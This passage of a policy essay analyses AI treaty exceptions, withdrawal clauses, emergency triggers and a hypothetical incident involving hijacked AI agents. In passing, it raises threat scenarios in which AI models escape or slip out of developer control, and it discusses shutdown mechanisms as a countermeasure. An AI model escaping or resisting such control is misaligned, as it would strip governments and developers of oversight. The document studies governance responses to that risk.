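Kadi's case fits Kreuder-Sonnen's theory, since the measures were harsh and the sense of crisis had faded. A simpler explanation is that Kadi could go to a court and an outvoted government could not. The two explanations are hard to separate because the judgments also strengthened the argument about rights. Astrid Séville, another contributor to the collection by Heupel and colleagues, credits strong, independent courts with helping to keep Germany's Covid-19 restrictions within the law, and notes that international bodies lack some of the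 features that made this possible.

Review by regional courts also has a drawback, because if each region's judges could decide which Council orders to apply, states would regain some of the unilateral judgement that the Charter was supposed to replace. The risk was small in Kadi's case because the EU kept his assets frozen while it argued about the procedure. The UN's own Ombudsperson avoids this problem, since each decision applies everywhere, but the office covers only the sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. People on the Council's other sanctions lists have to use a weaker procedure, and governments that object to the Council's permanent counter-terrorism laws have no comparable procedure.

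## What do AI agreements and drafts say about exceptions and exit?

The UN Security Council could in principle call a dangerous AI system a threat to the peace and order every state to act. But governments writing rules specifically for AI have mostly left security matters to each state. Researchers have proposed far stricter treaties, including one under which a state that leaves would have to give up its AI chips.

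### What the Council of Europe and the EU left out

The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limit on how powerful a system may become. A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

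These exclusions are broader than an emergency exception because a government can use them without claiming an emergency, telling anyone it is doing so, or setting an end date. The research exclusion could matter most in a catastrophe, because a company's most dangerous model may be one it has not released. A test that might let such a model escape would arguably threaten the right to life and so fall under the convention, but the text sets no threshold.

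The security exclusion doesn't contain the words "it considers", so under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Nicaragua case, a court could decide for itself whether an activity really concerns national security. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) also reads the exclusion fairly narrowly. Under its reading, the convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, and it covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. But in practice the state decides whether the exclusion applies, because the convention gives no court jurisdiction. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and each sets up its own independent domestic oversight body.

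During the drafting, ECNL (2023), a European centre for non-profit law, pointed out that human rights treaties already allow security restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. This is a good argument that the convention's national security exclusion was unnecessary. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the centre, later called the convention "fraught with caveats", and SecurityWeek, which quotes her, adds that governments can call almost anything national security in tense times. However, the human rights treaties still apply to security uses of AI, so the exclusion doesn't remove existing protections.

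The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union has ratified, on 15 May 2026, and its ratification does not count toward the three because it is not a member state of the Council. Once the convention is in force, a party can leave without giving a reason. Its exit takes effect on the first day of the month that follows a three-month notice period, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May.

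The EU's AI Act of 2024 is already law, although its duties apply in stages. It excludes systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research before a product reaches the market. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security. A member state may therefore not be able to decide alone whether the exclusion applies.

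The Act also has an emergency clause that lets a national authority temporarily allow a high-risk system onto the market before the usual checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life. The permission stands unless another member state or the European Commission objects within 15 days, in which case the Commission decides.

### Do states already have a duty to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate the most extreme AI risks even if they never sign an AI treaty. Their argument runs roughly like this:

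1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but generally agree that the risk is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a state should not put off preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if delay might lead to irreversible harm.
3. This principle is a general principle of international law.
4. The right to life in human rights law requires states to protect people, as well as not to kill them.
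5. States must therefore take regulatory action against the risk of extinction from AI.

The third step is the most doubtful, because in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. If the step fails, a narrower duty to protect life from foreseeable threats might remain, but it would be harder to apply to a danger that nobody can estimate well.

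If the duty exists, it might limit a plea of necessity. Suppose Norland breaks its treaty limit on the size of AI models and pleads necessity, because Sudmark is about to build a dangerous model and Norland wants to build one first. If Norland had failed for years to regulate its own AI companies, Sudmark could argue that this failure contributed to the emergency, which would defeat the plea. Norland also could not suspend the duty by derogation, because no state may suspend the right to life. The duty would continue even if Norland left the AI treaty.

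But the duty is too vague to do much more than this. It doesn't specify which models Norland must ban, and Norland could reply that beating a careless rival is the best way to protect life. The duty is also not on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms, so it would not rule out every excuse. Even without this duty, the danger that Norland's own model posed to other countries would count against the plea of necessity, which cannot excuse a breach that seriously impairs an essential interest of the international community.

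### A draft treaty that disarms leavers

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, but they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

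The draft mainly limits training, the computation that produces an AI model. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for those above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

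The draft has no general security exception. A technical body can exempt activities such as medical research, but the United States and China, the first two members of the Executive Council, can each veto an exemption. Under Article III, the head of the technical body can also immediately change the limits on training, chip clusters and research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

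If someone discovered a method that made training ten times more efficient, the head of the technical body could cut the limit to 10²³ operations that day. After thirty days, either China or the United States could bring back the old limit by withholding approval. The sunset rule protects states from an official's mistake, but here it would restore a limit that had become too loose. It would be safer to let an emergency tightening continue unless both governments rejected it. Other parties have no vote, and under Article XIV even an amendment to the treaty takes effect for everyone once the Council's members agree.

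Article XI sets short deadlines for disputes. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then call for sanctions or order the state to give up hardware. But the Council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a decision against itself, much as it can in the Security Council.

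Article XII allows a single state to act without the Council. If a party has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, it may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the Council reviews them afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so an attacker would not have to prove the other side's intent.

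Scher and colleagues base Article XII on self-defence under the UN Charter. This is very hard to reconcile with the Charter's requirement of an armed attack, since training a model is not one. A treaty cannot override the Charter, and a state that never joined has not agreed to let others bomb it. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but the fact that governments carry out such strikes does not make them lawful. Article XII also invites the unilateralist's curse, because the party with the most alarming estimate could start a war before the Council had reviewed its evidence. The case for the article is that a joint decision might come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

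### Leaving without the chips

Article XV of the draft lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording resembles Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the notice period is twelve months instead of three, and the party need not describe the events. During the notice period, it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions. The draft is meant to prevent a party from leaving with its AI capabilities intact, as North Korea kept its nuclear facilities when it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

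The draft also tries to limit what a state could do if it refused to hand over its chips. Under Article VI, the Executive Council may cap annual world production of AI chips. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly, but would stop a state from stockpiling enough chips to build superintelligence soon after leaving.

A rough calculation shows why the stockpile matters. An H100 chip at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would need, but suppose it took 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft's limit.

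| H100s the leaver keeps | Time to finish the training run |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2 years |
| 30,000 | About 13 months |
| 100,000 | About 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days |

A state with 100,000 chips that broke its promises on the day it gave notice could finish eight months before the notice ran out. If it had only 10,000 chips, other states would have years to respond. Better algorithms shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10,000 chips could do in a year's time what 30,000 do now. This is why the draft restricts AI research as well as chips.

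The handover is easiest to enforce against weak states. If the United States or China gave notice and kept its chips, the other states would have to accept this or attack a nuclear power. The draft's commentary suggests technical alternatives, such as a switch that lets each of the two countries permanently disable the other's chips, but the treaty text doesn't require any.

### Finke's five years and four months

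A treaty that limits AI also needs a way to loosen its limits once AI is safer. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) examines this for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, that some less advanced states have not, and that no member can switch off another's chips.

Finke judges each possible condition for loosening the limits by four criteria. In his order of priority, it should track the real level of risk (accuracy), leave states enough control over their own decisions (sovereignty), be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties (precedent). His ratings show how these conflict:

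| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| States set up a joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and preparation make enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Only progress in safety rates high on accuracy, but nobody can yet specify how much progress is enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work this out. If members cannot agree on its proposals after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

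This fixed term gives members a deadline for agreeing, but it also favours those who want no limits, because they can refuse every proposal and wait for the limits to expire. Finke recognises that companies expecting the limits to end would prepare, for example by building data centres. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limits instead continue if governments disagree, so those who want to keep them need only refuse changes.

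Finke also recommends letting members withdraw for extraordinary events, on four months' notice. He imagines a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members should be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so the notice should be no longer than that. (The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale centre, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would take twelve months.) Four months is fairly short compared with earlier treaties, at the 28th percentile of the sample that Koremenos and Nau studied.

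The figure works only if members notice the construction immediately. Suppose Sudmark is outside the agreement and takes four months to build a data centre. If Norland discovers the work after two months, Norland will be free two months after the data centre is finished. That delay may not be fatal, since Norland already has data centres and Sudmark still has to train its model.

The present pace of AI progress is a bigger problem. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, an outsider gains the equivalent of about 44% more computation in four months without adding a chip. Progress could speed up further because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Data centre construction would then be a poor guide to how soon an outsider might catch up. Threefold annual improvement would also weaken the limit itself, because after five years a run at the limit would achieve what takes 243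 times as much computation today, unless the agreement also slowed research.

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the leaders stopped improving and a developer seven months behind kept its usual pace, it would catch up about three months after a four-month notice period ended. Four months may be short enough in Finke's scenario, because China is a member and outsiders are probably further behind. If China stayed outside, the margin would be only three months, which faster progress or a late discovery could eliminate. In either case, having a technical body update the notice period as conditions changed would be safer than fixing it in the treaty.

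### Easy exit and barred exit

A short notice period makes it easier for members to respond to an outsider, but also to start a race among themselves. Suppose Norland and Sudmark are both members, and Norland gives four months' notice. Sudmark can give notice the next day, so both will be free at almost the same time. Norland gains little from going first unless it has prepared better. Each country therefore has a reason to stockpile chips while it is still a member, and each will see the other's stockpile as a sign that it plans to leave. A production cap reduces this problem even if nobody ever withdraws.

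A treaty can instead bar exit for a time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of five powers until at least the end of 1936, and a party had to give two years' notice to end it. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Finke considers the treaty a relative success, although several parties broke its rules or its spirit. He would omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

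However, a government that cannot leave an agreement may violate it instead. Finke expects violations to become more likely if an agreement leaves states too little sovereignty, especially since governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects. A secret breach would be worse than an open withdrawal because other states would get no warning. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state might also try to leave by invoking a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that an outsider catching up could qualify. That seems doubtful because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and people drafting AI treaties already worry about this danger most.

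Barring or penalising exit may also deter states from joining. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to overcome this by making it worse to stay out than to join. Members may keep AI chips under supervision, while outsiders cannot buy them and risk Protective Actions. This is a hard bargain for a middle power such as Norland, which would have no vote on the limits and would lose its chips if it left. Such pressure also carries a legal risk, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state concluded it because of a threat of force that violates the UN Charter. Refusing to sell chips to Norland would not meet that test, but threatening to bomb its data centres might.

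Finke's main reason for allowing withdrawal is that an outsider might catch up. This would threaten all the members at once, so they could respond together by putting pressure on the outsider or temporarily raising the limit. If they raised the limit, inspectors could stay in the data centres and members would still know what the others were training. If members withdrew separately, they would lose both the limit and the inspections just as a race began.

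## How could a joint emergency mechanism for AI work?

Members of an AI treaty could respond together to a sudden danger only if they had agreed beforehand on how to make decisions. No such procedure exists for AI, though researchers have proposed many of its parts. In November 2026, governments came closer to addressing the subject than they had before, but they made few commitments that they could not withdraw.

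### Why AI emergencies are hard for law

An AI emergency might develop within hours. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries in a single day (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, 2026). Even the International Energy Agency's oil-sharing rules, which allow eight days for a decision, might be too slow.

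Companies also hold most of the evidence. The firm that runs a model has its logs, and a government may have no legal means of getting them. The magazine TIME described a think tank's warning that British officials lacked the power to make technology companies share information in an emergency, or to restrict public access to a model. Some dangers leave no trace in any company's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered certain state-run influence campaigns that no AI developer could have seen, according to Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*

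Governments may not know for some time whether AI caused an emergency. The legal scholar Jon Truby, in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, expects that in many cases the first signs will look like an ordinary outage or security failure. A state that pleads necessity has to show a grave and imminent peril, which is hard if it can't say what is happening.

Finally, a state that stops may lose some of its lead. If its companies are seven months ahead, a 30-day pause that rivals don't join uses up about a seventh of that. This gives the leading state a reason to deny that there is an emergency and the states behind it a reason to declare one.

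### Drafting the response before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, doubt that governments will agree on binding limits for frontier AI in normal times. In their account, the United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outsiders examining its models and training. They think a serious crisis might break this deadlock, and want four things ready when it comes:

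1. Diplomats draft agreements in advance. The main duties are fixed, and optional parts suit different kinds of crisis.
2. The drafts contain "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Crossing one activates agreed steps.
3. Governments set up hotlines, like the one between Moscow and Washington that followed the Cuban missile crisis.
4. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models for governments, get a formal role in responding to crises.

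The 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol is an example of a prepared draft. The United States led the drafting of a text that was ready years before enough governments wanted it.

Their best evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, and officials broadly understood how the trouble was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers they already had. Governments then turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for how much capital banks should hold. Regulators now score the largest banks, and any bank above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

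That is a good precedent for a trigger agreed in advance but a weaker one for a treaty, because neither Basel III nor the Board's charter binds states under international law. Governments left it to their own legislatures to make the rules binding. Poorer countries that the crisis hurt had little say in the new rules.

The response to the WannaCry cyberattack was less well prepared. The attack used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the update. It locked files at more than a third of NHS trusts in England, and some others shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre worked with companies on the response, but a lone researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address. The attack cost the health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its handling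 of cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any international body with jurisdiction. The episode is evidence for giving technical experts a formal role, but it is much weaker evidence about hotlines or red lines, since neither played a part.

They find cooperation most likely when a crisis harms all the major powers alike and its cause is clear, and least likely when governments can blame one another, as they did over Covid-19. An unexplained failure involving one country's AI company would look more like Covid-19 than like the 2008 financial crisis, so by their own criteria an AI crisis may turn out badly. This seems a good reason to agree on a procedure now rather than count on a crisis to produce one. For that reason, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for governments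 to start building an international AI agency.

Truby thinks governments can manage without a new agency. His plan would draw on existing law on epidemics, nuclear accidents, telecommunications and cybercrime, and would be based at the United Nations. He defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event caused by AI that risks severe harm across borders and exceeds any one country's capacity to cope. The definition also covers events in which AI is only a suspected cause, so that governments can act before investigators finish. A named coordinator would bring governments together, each country would have a 24-hour contact point, and officials could use authenticated radio messages if the internet failed.

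His plan deals better with uncertainty than the Chatham House proposals do, but it leaves open who would vote on what. He has since asked who could legitimately speak for humanity if an AI system escaped control and people had to negotiate with it (Centre for International Law, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*).

### What governments agreed in November 2026

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the United States, China or Google. The developers promised to have ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. All the signatories promised to share information about serious incidents, but on a joint procedure they agreed only to explore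 "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown that Barbados hosted with the UN, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security". This was probably the same text with signatures added later. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that, at the close of the summit, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk, with shared tests and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted them to develop it within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline. The summit's own Call to Action was mostly a request for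 investment in AI capacity for poorer countries.

In September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Small states have also begun to look for protection outside treaties. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that, as a condition of buying a company's models, her government should have a "kill switch" to cut them off in an emergency.

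On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain wants the G20, which it will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

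The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. China may be more interested in emergency planning than its absence from the Paris list suggests. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), Chinese authorities now treat AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics and natural disasters, and require companies to report them. The paper describes the rules on preparing for such emergencies as underdeveloped. When Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the American government preferred to shield its AI industry from any regulation.

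The new international texts are not legally binding. Existing legal duties come from legislation such as the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, both of which require companies to report certain incidents.

| Text | Who is behind it | What it would add in an emergency | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies at first signing | Shutdown mechanisms and shared alerts | No, these are political promises |
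| Bridgetown Call to Action | The summit of 23 November | Mainly capacity in poorer countries | No |
| UN risk framework | Guterres, who wants it within a year | Common tests and independent oversight | Governments have not written it |
| Manchester Compact | Britain, for the G20 in 2027 | Human control and disclosure of incidents | Governments have not agreed on it, and G20 declarations are normally non-binding |
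| AI Act and SB 53 | EU and Californian legislators | Incident reports from companies | Yes, the companies they cover |

### Choosing the rules

A treaty that set up a joint emergency mechanism would need a trigger that works before the damage is done. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten incidents, some with invented variations. Three kinds of event escalate immediately, even if nobody has yet been harmed: a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or a developer loses control of a model. Other events normally have to cause severe harm and spread across borders before they escalate. Under these criteria, five of the ten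 incidents called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither.

Current laws mostly require reports only after harm occurs. Under SB 53, as Gomez and colleagues read it, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer can detect the theft but can't see what the thief does next, so its report may come too late. The International Health Regulations are better in this respect because they require states to report even a single case of smallpox. A list of such events, especially one to which experts can add missing cases, also avoids the problem with the oil-sharing threshold, which the 1979 shock did not trigger. But the criteria still have a large gap because, like existing laws, they leave out military AI. They therefore exclude an incident in which a military used AI to choose targets.

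Someone other than the state that claims the emergency should certify that the trigger has been met. A panel drawn from the safety institutes is the obvious candidate, but it would need more money and more members. Britain promised its institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major labs spend in a week, and China was not a founding member of the institutes' international network. If several institutes relied on the same company's logs, any error in the logs would affect all their findings. It would be better for one team to use the logs and another to use network traffic and reports from banks and hospitals. A regional body could serve as a second certifier if the panel stalled. In August 2024, Africa's disease control agency declared a continental emergency over mpox a day before WHO declared a global one.

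Measures that cause greater losses should need more votes. Suppose a measure would cause losses of C and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cause losses of D. The measure is worth taking if the probability of the disaster is greater than C/D.

| Measure | Cost | Disaster it would prevent | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one model for three days | $2 billion | $200 billion | 1% |
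| Halt all frontier training for six months | $100 billion | $200 billion | 50% |

If the short pause had only a 50% chance of working, the figure would rise from 1% to 2%, which is still low. Under a treaty with nine members, three votes might therefore be enough to keep a three-day pause in place, while a six-month halt should need six or seven.

The same reasoning can determine what happens if members fail to decide. Once the panel certifies an emergency, the three-day pause would start automatically and continue unless seven of the nine members voted to stop it, much as the oil agreement's measures go ahead unless enough members object. Longer measures would need a vote in favour. Members should never delete a model or destroy chips without such a vote, because they could not undo a mistake.

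The treaty should also list the permitted measures. Companies could be required to preserve their logs, pause a named model or slow a risky service, and governments could switch power grids and other infrastructure to manual control. A shutdown would reach only the copies that the company controls, not stolen weights or a model that anyone can download. In those cases, the useful measures would be warnings, software repairs and checks by data centres on who is renting their chips. Each member would first have to give its officials the necessary powers in domestic law, or the joint decision would bind a government without the power to carry it out. The list should exclude military force, since a treaty cannot widen what the UN Charter allows.

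A sunset rule could end the automatic pause after three days and any extension after 30 days. Each renewal would require a larger majority, since members who gain from a rival's pause would otherwise have a reason to prolong it. Reviewers outside the panel would examine the evidence within 90 days, in private where necessary, and could order compensation if the alarm was false and nobody could reasonably have believed it.

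States are unlikely to sign such a treaty if it leaves them unable to act while others argue. A limited fallback might let a member block the suspect service on its own territory if the panel has certified nothing after 24 hours. The block would last seven days at most, and the state would have to report it and accept good-faith review. A member that obstructed the panel should lose this right, because otherwise a government could gain the power to act alone by delaying the panel's decision.

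### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose nine states, including Norland and Sudmark, have a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs and keeps their markets open to one another's AI services. One morning card payments fail across Norland. Engineers trace the failures to thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, all running on a model owned by Corvane, a Sudmark company. Criminals have hijacked the agents, but nobody establishes this until day 9, and Norland's ministers fear that the model has escaped control.

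| Time | Unilateral exception | Joint decision | Joint decision with a reviewable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Payments fail | Payments fail | Payments fail |
| Hour 4 | Norland invokes a self-judging clause and blocks every AI service from Sudmark. Payments recover, but hospitals lose diagnostic software | Norland alerts the panel, which asks Corvane for its logs | Norland alerts the panel, which asks Corvane for its logs |
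| Hour 24 | Sudmark calls the block a pretext and stops selling AI chips to Norland | Corvane, fearing for its trade secrets, has sent nothing. The panel cannot certify an emergency | The deadline passes. Norland blocks Corvane's agents and nothing else, and payments recover |
| Hour 60 | The failures have spread abroad, and three more states impose their own blocks | The logs arrive, the panel certifies the emergency, and the agents pause in all nine states | The joint pause begins and replaces Norland's block |
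| Day 5 | The blocks continue | Members vote to extend the pause | Members vote to extend the pause |
| Day 9 | Corvane blames criminals, and Norland does not believe it | The panel confirms the hijacking, Corvane repairs the flaw, and the pause ends | The panel confirms the hijacking, Corvane repairs the flaw, and the pause ends |
| Day 30 | Norland exceeds the training cap, citing the same emergency | The treaty operates normally | The treaty operates normally |
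| Day 90 | The blocks and the chip ban are still in force | Reviewers blame Corvane for the delay | Reviewers blame Corvane for the delay and accept that Norland acted in good faith |

Norland's outage lasts four hours under the unilateral exception, 60 under the joint decision and 24 with the fallback. If the damage had become irreversible at hour 12, only the unilateral exception would have ended the outage in time. But the exception also does the most harm afterwards, because nobody both governments trust has seen the logs, so each can go on believing the worst of the other.

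The example depends on its assumptions. Sudmark might not have retaliated if it had been calmer, and the fallback would have been unnecessary if Corvane had been more cooperative. Most of the delay under the joint rules comes from the missing logs. If the treaty gave Corvane six hours to hand them over, and let the panel certify on the remaining evidence if Corvane refused, the pause could begin at about hour 10 in all nine states. That would help more than the fallback, which protects only the states that use it.

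### Four objections

Ten hours may still be far too slow for an attack that automated systems carry out in minutes, and no committee of governments will vote that fast. The companies would have to respond first, through shutdown mechanisms like those in the Paris Declaration, which trigger under conditions set in advance. The joint body would then decide whether to continue the pause, which it can do in a day. This is only a partial solution, because automatic shutdowns will sometimes trigger by mistake, and an attacker who learned the conditions could trigger them on purpose.

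Secrecy is harder to deal with. A company won't want rivals to learn how its model works, and an intelligence agency won't want to expose a source. But for most incidents, the panel would need logs and records of use, not the model's weights, which are what China most wants to keep from outsiders. A few cleared inspectors could examine the logs and records on the company's premises. Governments have accepted something similar before, in the EU's closed court hearings on security claims. None of this would work for secret military systems, for which a hotline is probably the most that rival governments would accept.

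The United States and China may refuse to join. Most of the companies that could cause such an emergency are in these two countries, so a mechanism without either would miss many of the worst cases. Other states could still seek commitments from companies directly. Three large American companies signed the Paris Declaration without their government, and Macron has argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. Together with Mottley's condition of sale, this requirement might get firms that want customers in Europe or the Caribbean to provide logs and carry out local shutdowns. It could not stop a training run in the United States or China, and either government could forbid its companies to cooperate. I don't expect it to persuade a government that thinks it is winning an AI race.

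A government might also declare an AI emergency to silence critics or hold back a competitor, and some of the permitted measures, such as slowing an online service, would serve both purposes well. Truby wants emergency powers to be lawful, proportionate and open to review, but people on the UN's terrorist sanctions list have waited a long time for review. A closed list of measures with short expiry dates would offer more protection, since a dishonest government would have to convince the panel again every few weeks. But it would do little to protect people whose government switched off a domestic service without telling the panel.
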